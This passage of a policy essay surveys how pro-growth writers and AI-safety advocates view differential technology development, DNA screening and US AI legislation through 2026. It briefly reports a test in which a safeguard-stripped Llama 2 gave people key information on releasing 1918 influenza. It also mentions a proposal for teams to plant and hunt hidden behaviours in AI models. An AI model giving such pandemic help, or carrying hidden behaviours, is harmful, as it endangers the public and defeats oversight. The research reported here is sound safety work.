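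Wealth may not make rivals careful, either. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Cowen's argument about China implies the same about AI. If he is right that America can't risk waiting, he has little reason to expect it to slow down once it is richer. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection, which Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*, that the worst dangers come from new technology and not from consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their revised model answers this objection by tying the hazard to technology.

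They say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, faster growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They cite Andreessen's manifesto as a reaction to calls for heavy AI regulation that might be read as opposing any sacrifice for safety, and say their paper offers no reasons for that view. A writer who cites the model against AI safety laws has to explain why the strict rules it relies on should come later, when the technology they are meant to control may arrive before them.

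Finally, the result applies to progress that speeds up in every field, so it doesn't cover a surge in AI while vaccines, computer security and alignment research advance at their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccine research while discouraging work that makes it easier to engineer germs could well reduce the danger of pandemics more than any change in the overall speed of science.

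## Steering technology instead of slowing it

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's suggestion about pandemics is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the speed of all technology. The approach appeals to both camps because progress writers get something to build and people worried about AI get protection. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2002, also wanted to slow dangerous technologies down, and many who like building defences don't accept slowing them.

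In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom doubted that bans could work on their own. In a passage that Nielsen (2024) quotes in full in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Bostrom argued that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent governments and none can watch everyone. He thought an imperfect ban was good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach of a ban on tiny self-replicating machines in the wild could be fatal. Governments can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to arrive before biological weapons spread.

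Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He writes that the locks on his house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also mentions ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML since 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen suspects a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

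### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a new name and a political outlook in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that delay does great harm, and he thought the FDA was far too slow to approve drugs. But he regarded AI as a new kind of mind that might overtake people, and he wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up because he thought the pursuit of profit wouldn't lead to good choices. The people he thanked for their help included Eli Dourado, a pro-growth economist, and Nate Soares, who runs the AI safety institute that Yudkowsky founded.

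Buterin called his approach "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argued that where attacking is easy, people need a powerful protector, who may never give up the power. They can live safely without one if they can easily defend themselves, as the Swiss have done behind their mountains. Secure software, for example, gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and fast vaccines give them less reason to police the infected. He wanted more defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and deception.

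This makes d/acc different from plans that put one trusted body in charge of advanced AI. Buterin asked his social media followers whether they would rather let a single group monopolise advanced AI for ten years or delay it by ten years for everybody. In all nine versions of the question, a majority chose delay. Nielsen (2023) replies in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder would naturally distrust central control.

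Nielsen liked the essay but thought it left out who would pay. Safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so companies supply too little. He noted that the makers of the COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin has since worked on ways to fund such goods. *d/acc* (Buterin 2025) describes "deep funding", in which jurors compare a small sample of projects, AI models fill in the remaining comparisons, and the system gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors. This could help a donor divide money sensibly, but it doesn't raise the money.

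### Solutionism

Jason Crawford calls his attitude "solutionism". A solutionist admits that a danger is real and treats it as a problem for people to solve, without assuming that progress will take care of it. In a 2021 article for MIT Technology Review, Crawford gave the example of William Crookes, a British chemist who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat because natural fertiliser was running out. Crookes was as alarmed as any pessimist, but he called on chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, and within fifteen years German chemists were doing it in a factory.

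Collier and Crawford agree about much of this in their exchange. Crawford says he is wary of complacent optimism, which assumes that progress is automatic or automatically good. He thinks people underestimate how much engineering safety takes, and recommends a 1923 history of Underwriters Laboratories as inspiration for people in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* covers insurance, subsidies and "bug bounties" (rewards for reporting flaws) as ways to deal with AI risk.

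Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894, when the engineer William Merrill set up a laboratory with support from insurers, who had sent him to check the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair the year before. It tested products and published lists of those that passed. Insurers and city inspectors came to expect listed goods, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to meet the laboratory's standards even though no regulator had to approve their products.

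METR, which Crawford likens to this laboratory, does similar work but is funded differently. Fires were common, so insurers knew roughly what they cost and saved money whenever a better switch prevented one. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set premiums, and none could pay the claims after one. So a company that ignores METR's tests doesn't face a higher premium.

### Safety that companies will and won't supply

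Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains when this kind of commercial pressure works. Crashes drove the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, out of service, and other manufacturers studied them and built safer aircraft. Passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. But when harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across everyone, customers don't punish the seller.

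Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. The market had solved the danger that customers could see. But CFCs were also damaging the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to discover this, and governments had to agree by treaty to phase CFCs out. DuPont, the largest producer, eventually supported the change, partly because it had been looking for substitutes for more than a decade and expected to sell them. The ban was easier to pass because the substitutes were nearly ready.

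Nielsen expects AI companies to supply visible kinds of safety, such as chatbots that refuse offensive requests, and to resist kinds that would slow their growth. He favours "coceleration", his word for developing safety and capability together, provided safety keeps up. He also thinks the two extreme camps make the same mistake when those who want to stop AI complain that nobody can describe a concrete path to safety and those who want to hurry complain that nobody can describe a concrete path to doom.

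### Two projects both camps support

Far-ultraviolet light could make indoor air safer, as chlorine did for drinking water. Ordinary germicidal lamps kill microbes but also burn skin and eyes, so people can't sit under them. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres. Dead skin cells and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of this light before it reaches living tissue, but airborne viruses and bacteria have no such covering. In a British-led experiment published in 2022, the lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air of a room-sized chamber by about 98% within five minutes, even as researchers kept releasing more.

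The lamps work in the laboratory, but it is harder to show that people under them fall ill less often, since people also catch infections at home and on the bus. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms need decent ventilation. They are still a long way from common use.

Effective altruists and progress people can want the same lamp without agreeing about extinction. Effective altruists want it mainly as protection against an engineered pandemic. Collier remembers telling friends that progress people might fund a study of it for a different reason, because people lose so much working time to ordinary colds and flu. About two days later, Crawford posted the same argument.

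Screening of DNA orders is further along. Most companies that make DNA to order belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members did about 80% of this synthesis as of 2024, according to Nielsen. They compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens and check who the customer is. If a customer without permission orders a sequence too close to a dangerous one, they refuse the order and tell the police.

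Membership is voluntary, and Nielsen considered the screening easy to evade because it searched for known sequences and their close relatives. The MIT test, in which nearly every supplier shipped disguised influenza fragments, supports his view. AI makes evasion even easier. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in Science that AI design tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers and the software's makers then developed a patch, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nielsen thinks that no single algorithm will solve the problem, and that safety depends on whether defenders learn faster than attackers.

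Defences can also help an attacker. A list of the most dangerous sequences would be useful to a terrorist, and the FBI concluded that a scientist in the army's biodefence programme sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. SecureDNA, a project that Kevin Esvelt helped to found and Crawford supports, tries to limit this problem by checking an encrypted form of each DNA order against a hidden list. The screening service doesn't learn what the customer is making, and the customer can't read the list. Its designers have also proposed keeping sealed records that an outside authority could unlock after an outbreak to find out who ordered the DNA.

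The American government has moved more slowly than the engineers. In 2024 the White House published rules requiring scientists with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but the officials missed the deadline.

### Which technologies to favour

Crawford accepts that people can steer technology, but he complains that he hears far more abstract advocacy of differential development than analysis of what to do in a given field. Without that analysis, he says, the idea turns into general calls to slow or stop, and he thought this was happening with AI in 2024. He exempted Esvelt's work on biology from this criticism. Collier replied that people in AI safety were also building things, such as better tests and methods for getting useful work out of AI systems that might be dangerous.

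Judging whether a technology is defensive is hard even for weapons, which people have argued about for decades. A missile shield sounds defensive, but critics of the one Ronald Reagan proposed said it might tempt the United States to strike first, since it would have less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen's other examples include brain implants, which might help people keep up with AI or might let companies control them. In 2002, Bostrom himself counted surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, and said superintelligence could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology. Collier called that "kind of wild to read now". Crawford thought it showed how badly even careful people predict which danger will matter.

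The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has done more than most to answer Crawford's complaint. In 2025 it published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for specific projects. *The Great Refactor* proposes using AI to rewrite the old open-source software that banks, hospitals and power companies rely on. Much of it is written in C and C++, which let a careless program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and hackers exploit those mistakes. AI would translate the code into Rust, a language that blocks most of them, covering 100 million lines by 2030 for about $100 million. That is about 0.03 percent of the $300 billion a year in safety spending that is optimal in Jones's model.

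Another of the institute's proposals would have DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pay some teams to plant hidden behaviours in AI models and others to find them. A third would help AI companies build data centres secure enough to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing their models. None of these projects requires a regulator to approve a model, so they suit people who distrust vetoes. They would also be worth having even if fears of a hostile superintelligence turned out to be wrong.

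AI safety research is harder to separate from the race to build better AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop the method, which later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use. Nielsen argues that such work speeds up AI, because customers and governments want systems that follow instructions. DARPA's search for hidden behaviours could have the same effect, since a company that trusts its model will release it sooner.

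It may also protect people less than it appears to. In a 2023 exercise, Esvelt's group gave participants two versions of Llama 2, a model anyone could download from Meta, and told them to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The standard version usually refused, but a version retrained to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nielsen concludes that once people know how to build well-behaved systems, somebody will also build badly behaved ones.

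Donors and governments therefore have reason to ask whether a company would have paid for alignment research anyway. The research is still worth doing, since a superintelligence that ignored its makers would be worse. But AI companies already pay to make their products obedient, while nobody owns the old software that *The Great Refactor* would repair, so public money would buy more there.

### When defences come too late

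Buterin was most persuaded by a criticism of his first essay from people in AI safety. They told him that his programme would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AI as capable as people might arrive within three years and superintelligence three years after that. Nobody can install air-cleaning equipment in all the world's buildings in that time. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect makes the problem worse, because hospitals that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to improve their security, while criminals will move sooner.

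In 2025 he went beyond building and proposed legal changes. He would start with liability, mainly for the people who use AI, but also for the companies that build and offer it, because they can afford to pay. He suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks on its way to doing catastrophic harm. This would give a laboratory or power company a strong reason to secure its computers, although it would also make victims of hacking pay for their weak security.

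If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a part that stops them working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all sign a permission each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. Home computers would be exempt.

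Such a pause would work only if the locks were already inside the chips when the emergency began, so governments would need to agree on them years earlier, when the danger still looked speculative. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

Crawford rejects this kind of control. He wants AI models tested and monitored, and the world better protected against pandemics and hackers. But he opposes licences for AI chips, computing clusters or training runs, and fears the surveillance needed to enforce them. He and Buterin could fund the same lamps and software repairs, though they disagree about whether anybody should be able to stop companies that have not yet harmed anyone from using their own computers.

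It may be impossible to build defences against some technologies. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Progress Forum, explains the image Bostrom introduced in 2019 of inventors drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been good for humanity, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nielsen's version is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover one eventually, that superintelligence would make this happen sooner, and that the only protection against the worst recipes is not to know them. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that Buterin's programme is sensible if no such recipes exist and only a good start if they do.

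Keeping people ignorant of dangerous knowledge means stopping some research, which would require monitoring. Nielsen disliked writing about surveillance and called it an idea of last resort, but thought the world would probably need more of it, with cryptography and rival institutions to limit its abuse. Almost everybody in this dispute accepts one limited form, the screening of DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences. Without a similar list for training runs, a rule strict enough to catch a dangerous one would also delay many harmless ones.

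## Which AI laws pro-growth writers accept and reject

Pro-growth writers who disagree about how dangerous AI is often agree about particular rules. Nearly all think companies should test their most capable models, and hardly any want the government to decide who may buy computer chips. They disagree about the rules in between. The table lists seven kinds of rule, from lightest to heaviest.

| Rule | What an AI developer must do | Pro-growth writers who accept it |
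|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may let officials or outside experts test a model before release | Nearly all of them |
| Required disclosure | Publish its safety plans and test results, and report serious incidents | Dean Ball, Samuel Hammond |
| Outside audit | Let an independent body check that it follows its plans | Ball, for companies that choose to take part |
| Liability | Pay for harm that its models cause | Vitalik Buterin; Ball, under the law that covers any other technology |
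| Pre-release approval | Wait for a regulator's consent before releasing a model | Derek Thompson, in principle, for products that are too dangerous to sell |
| Licences for chips or training runs | Get permission before it can use large amounts of computing power | Buterin, as an emergency brake that governments would prepare in advance |
| Ban | Not build the system | Hardly anyone outside the rationalist community |

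The order is approximate. Liability requires nothing of a company in advance, but one lost lawsuit could cost more than decades of audits. Some rules are also harder to carry out than they look. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues studied disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned that the solutions computer scientists propose may be illegal and the rules lawyers propose may be technically impossible.

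The biggest step is from liability to pre-release approval. Under the four lighter rules, a company can release a model when it likes and answer for it later. Under an approval rule, it must wait for permission, so an official can block the release by doing nothing. Most of the writers who object to veto points accept the lighter rules but reject pre-release approval.

### What Crawford, Pethokoukis and Ball would allow

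In Collier and Crawford's exchange of letters from June 2024, Jason Crawford accepted testing and monitoring but rejected pre-release approval and licences for chips or training runs. He also thought governments should avoid creating a new agency to regulate AI. He wanted companies to plan ahead with something like a responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to stronger precautions as its models become more capable. He warned effective altruists that if they ignored how these proposals fared in real politics, they might become "neo-Luddites" in practice while remaining optimists at heart.

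Crawford did not discuss whether the law should require companies to do what he recommended. Without such a requirement, a company can abandon its safety policy as soon as a rival gets ahead. A law requiring companies to publish a safety policy and follow it would fit his position, as long as enforcing it didn't require a new agency.

James Pethokoukis proposed his "report card" on 8 May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering formal oversight of AI. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Pethokoukis, Vice President Vance was alarmed enough to summon the heads of the AI companies and ask about the defences of small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities. Pethokoukis accepted that Mythos had changed the political debate but denied that it had changed the right policy, and he responded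 "Yikes" to the idea of FDA-style approval.

A school report tells parents how a pupil did and leaves them to decide what to do about it. A similar report for AI implies that somebody would grade each model and that a bad grade wouldn't by itself keep the model off the market. This would be a form of disclosure if companies graded themselves, and closer to an audit if outsiders did. But a grade, like a listing from Underwriters Laboratories, protects people only if the customer wants the safer product, and a criminal would use grades on hacking to choose the most dangerous model.

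Ball has written the most detailed proposals of the three. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Rules about uses would fall on every hospital or bank that adopts AI, and rules about models depend on thresholds that go out of date. Rules about companies can also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

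Ball's draft federal law, *Be It Enacted*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, combines transparency duties with limits on the states. For three years, states could not pass AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. The rest of the law would be permanent. Ball had earlier suggested protecting companies from many lawsuits if they joined a private certification scheme. He later had what he called a change of heart about the common law, the judge-made law under which people sue over injuries, and his draft lets courts apply it to AI as they would to any other technology.

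### SB 1047 and its veto

Senate Bill 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first AI safety bill to divide these writers in public. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Hammond proposed the same dollar threshold in his theses that year. The developer of such a model would have had to:

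- write a safety plan and follow it;
- be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control;
- refrain from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or help cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

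The bill combined disclosure, audits and liability but did not require companies to get permission from anyone. Companies would have judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state attorney general could have sued them. An early draft would have created a new state office for frontier models and made developers certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury. Wiener removed both provisions in August 2024, after objections from AI companies, including Anthropic.

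Ball attacked the bill in February 2024, arguing in part that a developer who lets anyone download a model can't promise that nobody will misuse it. The Abundance Institute also opposed the bill, in keeping with its advice to act on actual harms rather than hypothetical ones, as did Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z. Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander supported it. The Institute for Progress was not prominent on either side, and its *Launch Sequence* proposals are mostly about what government should build and fund.

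Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute thought the courts would strike the bill down. Rinehart (2024) wrote in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* that it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, the Stored Communications Act's limits on how companies may disclose their customers' data, and the constitutional doctrine that a state may not unduly burden trade with other states. Only one of the dozen or so people concerned with AI safety he had met knew of the free speech problem, and that person had learned of it from Rinehart's own work.

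The courts never tested his prediction, but it matters for later state laws. A requirement to publish a safety plan also raises free speech questions, though judges have long let governments make companies disclose plain facts about their products.

Rinehart also objected on economic grounds. He cited a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, which showed that waiting can be valuable because it leaves more choices open. He also cited Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who stressed two decades later that waiting also means losing returns. Arrow and Fisher's argument is strongest for decisions that people can't reverse, such as one that leads to a catastrophe. Rinehart thinks people should tolerate more risk than they do. He would accept even a large risk to human survival if advanced AI reduced mortality, the same condition that greatly raises the acceptable risk in Charles Jones's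 model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after heavy lobbying. In his veto message, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even a model's most basic functions, regardless of where the model was used.

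Pro-growth critics welcomed the veto but could take little comfort from the first of these reasons, because a bill that met Newsom's objection would have covered more companies, including the small ones that the $100 million threshold was meant to exempt.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise him. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended principles in the spirit of "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. Wiener drew on it for Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

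SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the 10²⁶ threshold. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

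The law does not require companies to undergo outside audits, build a shutdown switch or withhold a dangerous model. A company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply. These limits made the law acceptable to some of SB 1047's opponents, including Ball, who credited the drafters with restraint. Anthropic was the only major early supporter of regulation in California among the big AI companies, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*.

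New York went through a similar process in a single year. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added a new office to oversee the companies.

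Both governors therefore turned a bill that would have forbidden some releases into a law that requires companies to explain their safety practices. SB 53 and RAISE require less than Crawford wanted companies to do in 2024, since neither mandates a particular test. But they give legal force to the company policies he wanted.

### Who should write the rules

Many pro-growth writers who accept disclosure rules don't want each state to write its own. An AI company sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. Federal preemption would prevent this, but if Congress overrides state laws without passing its own, companies will face no disclosure rules.

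In 2024, Adam Thierer, a co-author of the Abundance Institute's paper on technopanics, proposed a "learning period" without new AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Abundance Institute supported the idea. Woolf describes how the ban failed in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, said she had voted for the bill without knowing that the ban was in it. Seventeen Republican governors objected that it would take away their power to protect their citizens. Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with some exemptions, but the deal collapsed. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

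Concern about child safety had a lot to do with that result. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator from Texas, feared that the ban would undo a law the state had just passed to protect children, and her legislature wouldn't meet again for two years. A moratorium that left such laws alone might have won more support.

The administration tried again, issuing an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025 and asking Congress in March 2026 to set a single national standard, according to the Hoover Institution. In June, just after Illinois passed a frontier AI bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll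 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

After criticism from outside groups, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override of state laws to the catastrophic risks their bill addressed. States would have kept their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft, then backed the bill, according to Rep. Trahan's office. In 2025, the push to override state laws had offered nothing in return, but by 2026 it included a federal safety law.

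### Wiener and Bores

Scott Wiener wrote California's AI safety bills and many of its best-known housing laws. His Senate Bill 35, from 2017, requires cities that have fallen behind their housing targets to approve, without discretionary hearings or an environmental report, any project that meets written standards on matters such as zoning, affordability and wages. His Senate Bill 79, from 2025, allows apartment buildings near major public transport stops even where local zoning forbids them.

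SB 53 is consistent with the housing laws. Those laws stop officials from refusing a project for reasons they think of after a developer proposes it, and SB 53 doesn't give officials that power over AI. Companies know beforehand what they have to publish, and nobody holds a hearing on whether they may release a model. SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with SB 35, because "unreasonable risk" is the kind of open-ended standard that lets people argue about a project indefinitely. Under SB 1047, though, the argument would have taken place in court and not before a release.

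In 2026 Wiener ran for the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. His opponent, Connie Chan, had Pelosi's endorsement and was one of the eight supervisors who voted in 2021 against the environmental report for 469 Stevenson Street. She conceded on 4 November with Wiener ahead 55.5% to 44.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

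Bores ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. A super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had picked him as its first target because of the RAISE Act. He lost the Democratic primary in June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher (Strauss 2026, *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat*). Neither result is strong evidence of voters' views on AI, because Bores had several rivals and San Francisco voters had been arguing about Wiener and housing for years.

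### Approval without a law

In May 2026, without any new law, federal officials were considering an approval process for AI models similar to the FDA's. Independent testers under government supervision would check a model before the public could use it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objected that AI models are not drugs and that an approval process would favour established companies. Ball discussed the plan on a podcast, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026).

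President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft of the order and in June signed a milder one, which expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. It allowed a developer to ask whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model" and then let the government and "trusted partners" try it before release to find and fix security holes. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said this resembled a "kick the tires" period that he and Ball had proposed. On paper, the order was the lightest rule on the scale, and a leading pro-growth writer had helped design it.

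The government then used other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic had to withdraw, and on Claude Mythos 5. Four members of Congress, including Obernolte, asked for the legal authority and technical evidence behind the decision (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

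Ball's June essay, *What Should Be Done*, called this licensing in practice, and he had predicted the result when Trump signed the order. Five Democratic senators took the same side in August, when they complained about the administration's secret standards (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026).

The episode was awkward for libertarians. The Cato Institute (2026) repeated that approval on the FDA's model would be a mistake for AI. But it conceded that the FDA at least has an established process, decides on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and answers to Congress, and it found none of this in the White House's improvised approach. Without a law that defines officials' powers, opponents of approval may in practice face officials who use whatever powers they can find.

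*Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, examines a design for mandatory testing in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would block unacceptably dangerous models and let the others through. CAISI is already part of the department that runs export controls, and it could use classified information more easily than a private tester. Neither advantage answers AEI's objection, because CAISI would still need to know which test results should stop a release.

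### The bills before Congress

By September 2026, senators had proposed heavy regulation of AI. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, none with a date for a vote. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that other Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models.

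In the House, Obernolte and Trahan's rewritten draft had become the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it on 23 July, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covered models above 10²⁶ calculations, with duties that grew with the company:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks.
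- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an audit each year.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending would also give a licensed outside organisation continuous access to its records. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

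The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. The limits on this power match what critics of vetocracy advise. A first order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew an order only with a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have the burden of proof. The outside organisations would judge whether, given the company's precautions, the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so the losses from delay would count. Only federal and state attorneys general could seek penalties, which would keep rivals and campaign groups from suing over the audits as neighbours sue over environmental reports.

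The bill would also have made these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, which would have constrained improvisation like that in June. So many limits slow the government's response, because a secretary who has to show that a catastrophe is imminent may not be able to do so until very late.

In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Bruce Yandle would point out that auditors have an interest in laws that require audits, but that interest doesn't make the audits useless.

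*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills under consideration at the start of December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not joined it, though he and Trahan were still talking.

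Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This requirement makes it the bill that most directly contradicts the positions of Crawford, Pethokoukis and Ball. It would rely on independent organisations to test models, as FRONTIER would. Hashim and his co-writers say the act would in effect put the Trump administration's practice into law.

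The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes further in some ways. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained abilities or how many resources the company put into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight, so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

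The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a company almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. That delay resembles those in environmental review and is awkward for a bill meant to keep pace with AI. The White House moved faster by asking for less, and its AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

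Some pro-growth writers have come to accept stricter AI laws since 2024, but Congress has moved much further in that direction. Ball went from attacking SB 1047 to drafting a national disclosure law and proposing a period of government testing. Thompson, who was first interested in removing obstacles, now accepts that the government may have to keep some products off the market. Crawford took his position before any of these bills, and two years later most of the movement's writers still won't accept anything stricter. Required disclosure has become ordinary, and audits may be next, but few of these writers accept a requirement for government approval. The events of June gave them new evidence of how officials might use the power to grant or refuse it.

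MONITOR fails Crawford's 2024 standard outright. The July version of FRONTIER comes closer to meeting it because, although it would create the sort of new regulator he hoped to avoid, it would not make companies ask permission before training or releasing a model. SAFE AI's limits on growth look much like the licences for training runs that he rejected. They are also the only part of the three bills that deals directly with Kelsey Piper's fear of automated AI research.

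## Local vetoes over data centres

American towns are already blocking data centres while Congress debates who may block an AI model. Data centres are the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, and the biggest use as much electricity as a city. A developer needs land with the right zoning, a connection to the power grid, an air permit if the site has its own generators, and often a tax deal with the local council. Opponents can fight each of these in hearings, referendums and courts. Pro-growth writers want to curb these methods, which neighbours also use against apartment blocks and power lines.

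Writers who object to vetocracy have to decide whether neighbours should also lose the power to block data centres, which provide no homes and may raise local electricity bills. For writers who fear AI, the question is whether to welcome a kind of veto that many of them would condemn if it blocked homes.

### Two projects

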